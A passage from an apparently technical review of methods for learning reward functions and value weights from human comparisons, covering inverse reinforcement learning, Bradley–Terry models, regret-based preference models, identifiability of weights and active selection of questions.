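In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method, the program learns the grounding from comparisons about single values and the weights from demonstrations. It learns value systems and uses pairwise comparisons, but none of these are overall comparisons, and it doesn't learn the weights from them.

Their main test is the simulated high-rise fire, which has 1,200 states and seven actions. The states describe features such as the intensity of the fire, the number of occupants and the firefighter's health, and the actions include evacuating people and preparing equipment. Each action in each state has two true scores between −1 and 1, one for professionalism and one for proximity. The scores follow rules that depend on the situation, which makes them harder to learn than a fuel gauge reading.

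To learn the grounding, the researchers drew 10,000 pairs from a pool of 9,000 trajectories, each 50 steps long. Most of the actions were random, so the pool included plenty of poor behaviour. A formula computed an exact grade for each comparison from the true scores, and one neural network per value learned to reproduce the grades.

The researchers tested the learned scores on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. They combined the scores for proximity and professionalism, using the same weights for the learned and true scores, and checked whether both combined scores ranked the same trajectory higher. Across six sets of weights, from proximity alone to professionalism alone, the learned and true rankings agreed on 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs.

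To learn the weights, they simulated six firefighters, one for each set of weights, and applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with arbitrary weights, works out how a firefighter with those weights would behave, and compares the resulting totals for professionalism and proximity with those of the firefighter it is learning from. If that firefighter's total for professionalism is higher, the program raises the weight on professionalism. It stops when the totals match, much as the Bradley–Terry fit stops when expected choices match actual ones.

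| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0, 1.0 | 0.001, 1.000 | 99.2% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 99.6% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800, 0.201 | 99.4% |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.4% |

These results use the learned grounding, so the small errors from the first stage did not build up in the second. That is useful to know, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. No human answered any questions, and the simulated firefighters made mistakes in exactly the way that maximum-entropy learning assumes. The program also took the firefighters' behaviour directly from their policies instead of estimating it from sampled trajectories, which amounts to having unlimited demonstrations.

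Real demonstrations would be much less informative. The firefighter who cared only about professionalism scored 4.91 on it over 50 steps, on average, and the one who cared only about proximity scored 4.25. On proximity their averages were 2.92 and 3.50. A program would have to detect differences of this size from however many shifts it could observe. (On the Shanghai road network, where the values overlap, several learned weights were well off even with perfect data.)

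### Learning the weights from comparisons of trajectories

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, did the reverse, learning the separate rewards from demonstrations and the weights from overall comparisons. The first stage turns each expert's demonstrations into one reward function, and the designers can add another by hand. The second stage starts by treating all sets of non-negative weights up to a certain size as equally likely. The program trains a policy on the average of these weights, gets a judgment of which of two resulting trajectories is better, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to make the weights that fit the judgment more likely. It then repeats these steps with the updated average.

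In one test, an agent in a burning room had 75 time steps to escort six lost people and use a fire extinguisher. The reward for using the extinguisher was written by hand, and the reward for helping people came from 50 demonstrations. A simulated judge compared pairs of trajectories and always preferred the one that saved more people, with time spent on the fire used only to break ties. This rule is lexicographic, but a weighted sum can reproduce it if the weight on people saved is large enough, because both quantities are bounded whole numbers. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher.

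Peschl and colleagues gave the single-reward method of Christiano and colleagues 1,000 answers from the same judge. The agent it trained saved almost as many people, 5.62, but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. The researchers suggest that a network that represents both goals in one reward can lose what it learned about the fire as it learns to save more people. The comparison is uneven because MORAL started with the fire reward and the demonstrations, while the other method had neither, but it shows how few answers a program needs when it only has to learn the weights.

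In a larger test, agents delivered packages, helped people and cleaned tiles in a grid that also contained breakable vases. The judge had a target ratio, such as three deliveries for each person helped and each tile cleaned, and preferred whichever trajectory came closer to it. MORAL mostly found policies that matched the target. But the judge had no value weights for MORAL to recover, so the learned weights are only settings that make the agent behave as the judge wants. They don't measure how much the judge cares about cleaning, for example.

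The same grid shows a limit on what comparisons can change in such a system. Both sets of demonstrations had avoided the vases. When a hostile judge then favoured whichever trajectory broke more of them, the agent still broke fewer as training went on. The judge's choices could only shift weight between two reward functions that both penalised breakage, and no weight could become negative. This is reassuring if the demonstrators were right, but it also means comparisons can't correct an error that all the demonstrators share.

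Later work replaced the demonstrations with comparisons. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) learn a vector of rewards from comparisons, along with a policy that adapts to any weights a user enters. On a simulated energy system and a simulated highway, their policies did better than policies trained on the true rewards. However, the method doesn't learn the judge's own weights. Each comparison comes with a set of weights, and the judge has to say which trajectory would be better if, for instance, safety counted for 0.7 and speed for 0.3. A simulated judge can calculate that, but a person who could do so reliably would already understand value weights well enough to state their own.

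Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues build on this method but ask easier questions. Each simulated person compares two trajectories overall and on each value. The program learns the grounding and the weights together from these answers, with one set of weights for each group of similar people. It continues to collect judgments on new trajectories as its policies improve.

| | Rewards come from | Weights come from |
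|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | overall comparisons (one reward) | no separate weights |
| Peschl and colleagues | demonstrations, or a designer | overall comparisons |
| Mu and colleagues | comparisons under stated weights | the user |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | graded single-value comparisons | demonstrations |
| Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues | single-value comparisons | overall comparisons |

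In a smaller version of the Firefighters environment, with 400 states and five actions, the learned grounding agreed with 96.7% of held-out answers about professionalism and 95.1% of those about proximity. The learned value systems agreed with 96.8% of overall answers. A version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons reached about 86% on each value and 91.5% overall, but no policy trained on its rewards scored above zero on both values. This is the same problem as in Pong, and it is a reason to test a learned value system on the behaviour it produces as well as on held-out answers.

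In all of these methods, the judge must pick a winner or call a tie. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows a fourth answer, that the two trajectories are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In its extension of Bradley–Terry, this answer becomes more likely the more the differences on the separate objectives diverge. The highway's weighted differences from the city centre are −0.6 on efficiency and +0.8 on sustainability. With one plausible choice of settings, the driver would pick the highway 19% of the time and the city centre 16%, call a tie 19% of the time, and call them incomparable 46% of the time.

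This uses answers that Christiano and colleagues discarded. But Drago and colleagues prove that no model that handles incomparability properly can keep the convenient shape of the ordinary likelihood, so a fitting program may get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best fit. An answer of "incomparable" also shows that two values conflict but gives little information about which should win, which is what someone estimating weights wants to know.

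### Do people judge the sum or the decisions?

Everything above assumes that people compare trajectories by their summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains damage, so it has the lower sum, yet most people would presumably prefer it.

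They propose that people compare clips by *regret*, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest total reward that anyone could still collect from state *s* onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = *V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + *V*(end)).

Perfect decisions have zero regret. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2 points, but the first pair has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4 (two wasted steps, and two more to undo them). The regret model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret instead of the difference in total points, which the usual model uses.

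To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination, with rewards expressed in dollars. They then collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips from 50 people. The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. It gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. This favours regret, but neither model predicted individual answers very well. The participants had also practised the game and knew where the destination was, which makes it easier to judge decisions.

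The difference can be large for a value weight. Suppose the driver with weights of 2 and 1 judges clips by regret, but a program assumes the driver judges them by summed reward. In one pair of clips, two cars leave the same junction, and the first gets ahead by 0.5 on efficiency. But it is racing towards a red light and will lose 0.4 of that lead after the clip ends. In the other pair, one car gains 0.5 on sustainability by burning less fuel, and nothing later cancels the gain. Each pair is otherwise equal.

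| | Faster car against slower car | Cleaner car against dirtier car |
|---|---|---|
| Lead within the clip | 0.5 on efficiency | 0.5 on sustainability |
| Change after the clip | −0.4 | 0 |
| Lead that the driver judges | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Difference in regret | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing the leading car | 55% | 62% |
| Weight that the program infers | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |

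The program estimates that sustainability has two and a half times the weight of efficiency, when it actually has half the weight. More answers to these questions would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong weights. In the five pairs of routes from the second section, it would choose the greener route every time, although the driver would choose the faster one twice. The error arises because time saved early in a trip is often lost later, while burnt fuel cannot be recovered. Any value whose gains tend to be reversed after the clip ends would be underweighted in the same way, and a value whose benefits come late, such as careful preparation, could be overweighted or even mistaken for a different value.

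Comparing complete trajectories avoids this problem in some settings. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models coincide when both trajectories start in the same state, both run until the task is over, and actions have predictable results. If the clips above ran until both cars arrived, the efficiency lead would be 0.1 and the program would infer the correct weight of 2. The objection therefore applies fully to comparisons of one-second clips but not to comparisons of whole routes between the same two places. The drawback is that longer clips take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that, beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

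Another option is to build regret into the learning program, but this can fail when people judge by summed reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives a case in which, because of this mismatch, the learned reward leads to behaviour people don't want. It proposes adding to each clip's sum the value of the state where the clip ends. If that value is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to summed reward, so the program doesn't have to rule out either way of judging in advance. *SP3O* (2026) also seeks a compromise between the two, on the grounds that regret requires people to know or estimate how good each action is compared with the best one. This is hard for someone watching an unfamiliar robot.

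The instructions may matter as much as the formula. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and how the question is worded. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues the idea of getting people to answer the way a program assumes. For value questions, it would help to state whether "which is safer?" refers to what happened in the clip or to what the driver risked.

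Researchers who look only at the resulting behaviour may never notice the problem. With about 180 or more of the human answers, both models in the van experiment led to nearly optimal driving, although the summed-reward model needed an extra batch of specially chosen pairs. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that a program that reads regret-based answers as summed reward learns something closer to each action's *advantage*, a measure of how good the action is compared with the best one, than to a reward. Christiano and colleagues saw a benefit from something similar. With 1,400 simulated answers, their agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to good results later. An agent can learn faster from such a reward, but an action's advantage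 already depends on how the person weighs the values, so a program that treats it as an alignment score mixes those weights back into the grounding.

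## What comparisons cannot determine

Even unlimited comparisons from a person who judges exactly as the model assumes would leave some questions about that person's priorities unanswered. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every possible pair would be enough to find a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Value weights are harder to identify, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour.

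### The size of the weights and the consistency of the person

Weights of 2 and 1 rank every route exactly as weights of 2/3 and 1/3 do, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat the two sets as equivalent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, the size of the weights also reflects how consistent the driver is, so the highway's chance falls from 55% with the larger weights to 52% with the smaller ones. To keep priorities apart from consistency, a program can add a noise parameter, *β*:

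P(*x* over *y*) = *σ*(*β*(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*d*ₘ)), with weights that sum to 1.

Our driver then has weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a *β* of 3.

Scaling the weights to sum to 1 but leaving out *β* fixes *β* at 1 for everybody, which can distort the ratio between the weights. Suppose a driver has the same priorities but is ten times as consistent. This driver picks the highway 88 times in 100, and picks the faster route in pair 2 (0.4 better on efficiency, 0.6 worse on sustainability) just as often. With *β* fixed at 1, no weights that sum to 1 make both choices that likely. The best fit is 0.60 and 0.40, which makes the two routes in pair 2 equally likely. Fitting *β* as well gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a *β* of 30.

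Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues force the weights to sum to 1 and use no *β*. Their program also learns the alignment scores, and larger scores can have the same effect as a larger *β*. But everyone shares those scores, so the program can't fully fit both a careful person and a careless one with the same priorities. A separate *β* for each person would fix this by adding one number per person, but we still couldn't tell why someone's *β* is low. A driver who hardly cares which route to take can give the same answers as one who cares but answers without much attention.

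Comparisons can reveal more about a reward function when people make mistakes than when they don't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each kind of data would reveal if there were no limit on its amount. If people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known *β*, comparisons of pieces of trajectories determine the reward of every possible step exactly. (Comparisons of complete trajectories alone leave some freedom to move reward between earlier and later steps.) If people never err, their answers reveal only which trajectory is better, not by how much. The extra information comes entirely from the assumed form of the errors, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

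### A separate scale for each value

Yes-or-no answers about a single value do not determine the scale of that value's scores. Suppose everybody can tell which of the two original routes burns less fuel. Sustainability scores of −2.0 and −1.2 fit their answers, but so do −0.5 and −0.3. With the second pair, the program has to raise the sustainability weight from 1 to 4 to reproduce the driver's overall choices, which moves sustainability above efficiency in the priority ordering. A change of units has the same effect, as the second section showed, but somebody chose the unit in that case, while the scale of learned scores can depend on how training happened to go.

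If the answers contain errors, the Bradley–Terry model does set a scale, though perhaps not the one a researcher wants. Suppose people pick the faster of two routes 90% of the time but the more comfortable one only 60%, because comfort is harder to judge. The fitted scores differ by 2.2 on efficiency and by 0.4 on comfort. If a driver cares equally about those two differences, comfort gets more than five times the weight of efficiency.

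Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose graded comparisons as a solution and prove three propositions about when such grades are enough. The highway's true lead of 0.8 on sustainability corresponds to a grade of 0.69, while scores a quarter of the size would give 0.55, so a single exact grade rules out the smaller scores.

The first proposition covers trajectories that appear in the comparisons. If the grades follow the formula exactly, the program fits them perfectly, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, then each learned score equals the true score plus the same constant. This is because each grade fixes the difference between two scores, and differences add up along the chain. For example, if people have graded the highway against the city centre and against a third route, those grades also determine how the city centre compares with the third route. If no chain links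 two groups of trajectories, each group can have a different constant, so the grades don't determine how scores in one group compare with scores in the other.

According to the second proposition, any person's weights will still rank the trajectories correctly if the learned scores equal the true ones multiplied by the same positive number for all values, plus a constant for each value. If the program instead halves only the sustainability scores, the driver with weights of 2 and 1 gets totals of −4.6 for the city centre and −4.8 for the highway, so the wrong route ranks higher.

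The third extends the result to trajectories that nobody has graded. It requires each value's reward to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of *p* measured features of each step, such as fuel and time. Grades for *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories then recover the reward exactly, everywhere. To check whether trajectories are well chosen, one can list each one's feature totals as a row of a table and add a 1 at the end; no row may be a weighted sum of the others. The Shanghai road network has three features, so four routes could be enough. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, people usually don't know whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to pick. They used 7,000 graded pairs for this network.

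Grades still require a common scale, because the method assumes that a grade of 0.69 means the same difference on every value. The suggested substitute, rating each trajectory on a short scale, has the same requirement. A one-point lead always becomes a grade of 0.73, so one point of professionalism has to equal one point of proximity. Whoever writes the descriptions for the two rating scales therefore decides how much professionalism equals a given amount of proximity, perhaps without realising it.

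Their experiments don't test this premise, because a formula computed the grades. The setup also built in information about the scale. In the Firefighters test, for instance, the network could only produce rewards in the true range, −1 to 1.

### Whether people can supply the grades

People can give useful graded answers. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a person compares two trajectories by placing a slider between −1 and 1. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reports that sliders significantly improved learning compared with plain choices in simulations and a user study, though participants found plain choices slightly easier.

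The propositions require exact grades, however, and small errors in a grade can greatly change the implied difference in scores. Moving a slider from 0.55 to 0.60 doubles that difference, and moving it from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 2.9 to 4.6. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI replies on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated their judgments three days later, and they preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Answers of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the study used only the "much better" ones to test models. If people can't reliably reproduce the direction of a slight preference, it seems they can't grade its strength exactly either.

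It is also unclear what a strong preference measures. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, a collection of judgments on AI replies. When several annotators agreed on the better reply, stronger judgments predicted more agreement from another annotator whose answer the researchers had held back. Strength therefore carries information, but the researchers could not tell whether it reflected a large difference in quality or a modest one that was easy to see, which is the same problem as with *β*.

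Grades may not be comparable from one kind of question to another, either. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times, stated strength and agreement among annotators as signs of a strong preference, but only within groups of similar comparisons, because annotators and tasks differ. The second proposition, however, requires strengths that are comparable across values. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) distinguishes annotators who misstate the strength of their preferences from those who answer at random. Exaggerating every difference by the same factor does not distort the value weights, but a person who exaggerates only differences in safety inflates the safety scores, and the program then gives safety too little weight.

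A less demanding remedy is to fix two reference trajectories for each value, score them 0 and 1, and define the value's weight as the importance of moving from the first to the second. People can then score the trajectories in between by comparing them with gambles. For example, a trajectory scores 0.5 on safety if a person thinks it serves safety as well as a coin toss between the two references. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of gambles reveal the relative sizes of differences even when people make no errors. Somebody still has to choose the references, but others can see which ones were chosen.

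### Values that rise and fall together

The road network is the clearest case of weights being learned incorrectly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated ten drivers with different weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and learned those weights from the drivers' routes. The second-to-last column gives the share of random pairs of trajectories that the learned and true value systems ranked the same way.

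| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly | Order of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% | kept; tied values 0.001 apart |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% | kept |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% | kept |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% | kept, with the tie |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 99.6% | kept |
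| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% | kept |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% | kept; tied values 0.051 apart |
| 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.615, 0.007, 0.377 | 98.6% | kept |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% | kept |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% | three-way tie, up to 0.037 apart |

The ordering was more stable than the weights. No two values with different true weights changed places in any row, but some margins nearly vanished. In the second row, efficiency's lead over comfort shrank from 0.34 to 0.04. These figures are averages over ten runs, so the order may have flipped in some runs.

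The second driver does not care about fuel, and the last driver cares equally about all three values, yet their routes' average scores differ by at most 0.002 on any value. The weights learned for the second driver lie roughly between the two drivers' actual weights. The program's routes matched each driver's exactly, apart from ties, so watching more trips to the same destination would not have helped.

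Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also tend to save fuel, so the program can shift weight between efficiency and sustainability without changing the routes. Longer roads take more time and use more fuel, which strengthens the link.

These weights came from behaviour, but comparisons have the same problem because they too depend only on differences in scores. In the earlier example of values A, B and C, the same option always served both A and B, so no number of answers to those dilemmas could show which of the two mattered more.

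When the link is looser, comparisons have an advantage over watching trips. The second driver's learned weights reproduce all the driver's routes but get 5% of the random pairs wrong, so answers to those pairs would expose the error. But many of those pairs are probably close calls, so a person who makes mistakes might have to answer them many times. Pairs that set the two values against each other work better. For example, driving on a primary road in this network takes less than a third as long as driving the same distance on a tertiary road but burns about 70% more fuel.

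If the world contains no such pairs, the ambiguity is harmless until the world changes, because all the weights that fit the comparisons lead to the same routes. It matters once the city opens a fast road on which cars burn a lot of fuel. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues also found cases in which two learned value systems with distinct preferences led to the same policy, so identical behaviour is weak evidence of identical priorities.

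Accurate predictions of people's answers are also weak evidence that a program has learned the right weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study prediction and weight recovery as separate goals. They prove that if people make no errors, a program can learn to predict their answers to new pairs from the same source, using a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of values. They also prove that no such guarantee exists for recovering the weights.

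### Values that the questions never test

If the two options in every pair are equally comfortable, the comfort weight multiplies zero each time and has no effect on any prediction. The 8,092 comparisons in the kidney study cannot show how much waiting time should count, because no patient profile mentioned it. A program's settings determine the weight it reports for such a value. A prior centred on zero gives a weight of zero, which readers could mistake for evidence that nobody cares about the value.

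Forcing the weights to sum to 1 can make this worse. Suppose a careless driver picks the highway only 51 times in 100, and the faster route in pair 2 equally often. Weights of 0.4 on efficiency and 0.2 on sustainability fit these answers. If comfort is also on the list, the program has to assign it the remaining 0.4. That weight results from the driver's carelessness, not a preference for comfort, because the routes never differed in comfort.

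A pair can also differ on every value and still reveal little if the same option is better on all of them. When answers are error-free, everyone picks that option whatever their priorities, and Ge and colleagues use such pairs to prove that these answers may leave the weights undetermined. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people pick the better option does carry information about the weights. For example, an option that leads by 0.5 on efficiency and 0.1 on sustainability wins 75% of the time with weights of 2 and 1, and 67% with weights of 1 and 2. But that inference relies on the error model being right, whereas a pair in which each option is better on some value is informative even without an error model.

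Estimating the weight of an untested value requires comparisons that vary it, preferably against the values that matter most. Until those comparisons are made, a report should list the weight as unknown.

### Checking a set of questions

A researcher can detect several of these problems before anyone answers. Make a table with one row per pair and one column per value, and fill it with the differences in alignment scores:

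| Pair | Efficiency | Sustainability | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The *rank* of this matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others chosen. Any statistical package can compute it. If the rank equals the number of values, unlimited answers would determine the weights, given the Bradley–Terry model and a known *β*. Here the rank is 2, because the sustainability column is half the efficiency column. Adding 1 to the efficiency weight and subtracting 2 from the sustainability weight therefore changes no prediction. An untested value has a column of zeros, which also lowers the rank.

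A fourth pair with differences of 0.3, −0.2 and 0 raises the rank to 3, and so does one with differences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. But the same change in the weights shifts the total by 0.7 for the first pair and only 0.1 for the second, so the second needs roughly 49 times as many answers to detect that change equally well.

*Conditioning* measures this difference between barely and comfortably full rank. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose and dividing by the number of comparisons gives a second matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue measures how much the pairs vary in the direction in which they vary least. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) bounds the error of a Bradley–Terry fit in terms of this second matrix, and Ge and colleagues show that the bound extends to the weights themselves as long as the smallest eigenvalue is bounded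 away from zero.

For the 40 answers from the section on the Bradley–Terry model, the eigenvalues are 0.617 and 0.008. The direction with the smaller eigenvalue is almost exactly 2 to 1, the same ratio as the driver's own weights, so those questions are worst at determining the overall size of the weights. With 4,000 such answers, the ratio would be accurate to about 5% and the size only to about 16%. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about how consistently this driver chooses, which a researcher who only wants the ordering could accept.

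The columns should be in comparable units before anyone judges the eigenvalues, because rescaling a column changes the eigenvalues but not the rank. The check also can't detect a value that is missing from the table. It can pass a set of pairs in which one option is always better on everything, so it is also worth checking that any two values have opposite signs in at least some of the pairs.

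## Choosing the next comparison so that fewer are needed

A researcher who writes all the comparisons in advance will waste some of them, because early answers often make later answers predictable. In *active querying*, a program uses the answers so far to choose each new comparison.

With two values, this works like a guessing game. Every pair that sets efficiency against sustainability has a point of indifference, the efficiency weight at which the two routes have equal totals. If one route leads by *a* on efficiency, the other leads by *b* on sustainability, and the weights sum to 1, that point is *b*/(*a* + *b*). For the city centre and the highway it is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. A pair with equal leads has its point of indifference at 0.5, so the answer shows which value has the larger weight. The next question splits the remaining half, and so on. For the driver with weights of 2/3 and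 1/3, the first five questions go like this:

| Question | Point of indifference | Driver takes | Efficiency weight is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | faster | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | greener | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | faster | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | greener | 0.625 and 0.6875 |
| 5 | 0.65625 | faster | 0.65625 and 0.6875 |

Each answer halves the range, so five answers leave a width of 1/32, or about 0.03. The first answer settled the order of the values, and the other four only narrowed the range for the weight.

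All this assumes that the driver never makes a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with weights of 2 and 1 and leads that add up to 1, this driver answers the first question correctly 62% of the time and the fifth only 51%. Leads ten times as large would raise those figures to 99% and 58%. Halving always moves towards pairs that the driver finds nearly equal, so a good rule for choosing questions must also account for how reliably the person can answer them.

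### How many answers six values need

With more values, finding the order and finding the weights become separate tasks. To sort six values, a program can ask about pairs of options that differ on only two values, where each option is better on a different one by the same amount. Each answer then shows which of the two values has the larger weight. Six values have 720 possible orders, and nine yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most 512, so any method needs at least 10 answers in the worst case. Asking about every pair of values would take 15.

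We can infer little about the weights from the order alone. Two people can rank six values in the same order, one with weights of 0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, and the other with weights of 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.155 and 0.145. The first person cares about almost nothing except one value, while the second cares about all six nearly equally.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for the second task, any method that always learns the weights on *d* values to within *ε* needs a number of answers at least proportional to *d* log(1/*ε*) in the worst case. The proof compares the number of weight sets that the program has to tell apart with the number of possible answer sequences. The number of weight sets grows like (1/*ε*)^(*d* − 1), which is about 3.2 million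 for six values and a precision of 0.05, ignoring a constant factor. If "too close to call" is a possible answer, *Q* questions can produce at most 3^*Q* sequences of answers, and it takes 14 questions to exceed 3.2 million. With only two possible answers, it takes 22. In this example, ten times the precision adds only about 10 three-way questions to the minimum.

The low count depends on the weighted-sum assumption. Zilberstein and colleagues also consider the case where the program knows only that more of a value is never worse for a person. Even finding the outcome with the highest combined score for two people can then take a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of values.

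### Volume removal and information gain

Rules for choosing comparisons when people make mistakes usually follow the same loop. The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and draws a sample of weight sets from it. For each candidate pair, it calculates how likely each answer is under each sampled set, then scores the pair. It asks about the pair with the best score, updates the distribution with the answer and starts again. It looks only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable.

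One popular score is *volume removal*. If people made no mistakes, the program would look for the question whose answer it expects to rule out the most weights. With mistakes, an answer leaves each set of weights with only a share of its probability, equal to the chance that those weights gave to the answer. Let *p* be the average predicted chance that the person chooses the first option. That answer arrives with probability *p* and leaves *p* of the total, while the other arrives with probability 1 − *p* and leaves 1 − *p*. The expected amount removed is therefore

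1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²,

which is highest, at one half, when the two answers are equally likely.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that a question about two identical trajectories reaches this maximum. Whatever the person answers, every set of weights loses exactly half its probability, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 restores the original distribution. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best question tends to stop at some other pair that is only the best among its neighbours.

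They propose scoring questions by *information gain* instead, the amount by which the program expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. For a choice with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Then

information gain = *H*(average of *p*) − average of *H*(*p*),

with both averages taken over the sampled weights. The first term measures how unsure the program is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, given their actual weights. A good question has a high first term and a low second one, so the program can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy.

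Suppose a program considers only two sets of weights, 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, and thinks them equally likely.

| First route compared with the second | Chance of choosing it, weights 2 and 1 | Chance of choosing it, weights 1 and 2 | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 better on efficiency, 0.1 worse on sustainability | 52% | 48% | 0.50 | 0.002 |
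| 4 better on efficiency, 4 worse on sustainability | 98% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1 better on both | 95% | 95% | 0.09 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the first three questions equally, although the third is worth more than 400 times as much as the second. Both rules avoid the last question, whose answer is predictable.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that needs to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Splitting that range in half means asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, and those speeds are too close for anyone to tell apart.

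The 2019 tests compared the two rules with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one, and rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart. At the end, they watched one trajectory based on what each rule had learned, and on average preferred the one from information gain. With simulated users, information gain learned faster in all four test environments, though its questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones.

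These results support information gain over volume removal quite well, but Bıyık and colleagues first asked people to rank the features by importance, to make their answers more consistent. Participants in a value survey might not have that advantage. The rule also relies on the Bradley–Terry model to identify which questions are easy. The program cannot detect when someone finds a choice between two lives hard because the stakes are high rather than because the totals are close.

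It is also less clear than it first seemed how well a rule can do by looking only one question ahead. The 2019 paper offered a proof that greedily choosing each question by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. In the 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues write that information gain has no such guarantee. The proof would need a question's value never to rise after other questions are answered, whatever the answers, but it can rise. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the volume removed, which comparing identical trajectories also maximises.

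Information gain makes it simple to decide when to stop. The designer sets a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. Someone still has to choose how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a person's time.

### Regret, cutting planes and sieving

Other rules keep the set of all weights that fit the answers so far, perhaps with a small allowance for error, rather than assigning probabilities to the weights.

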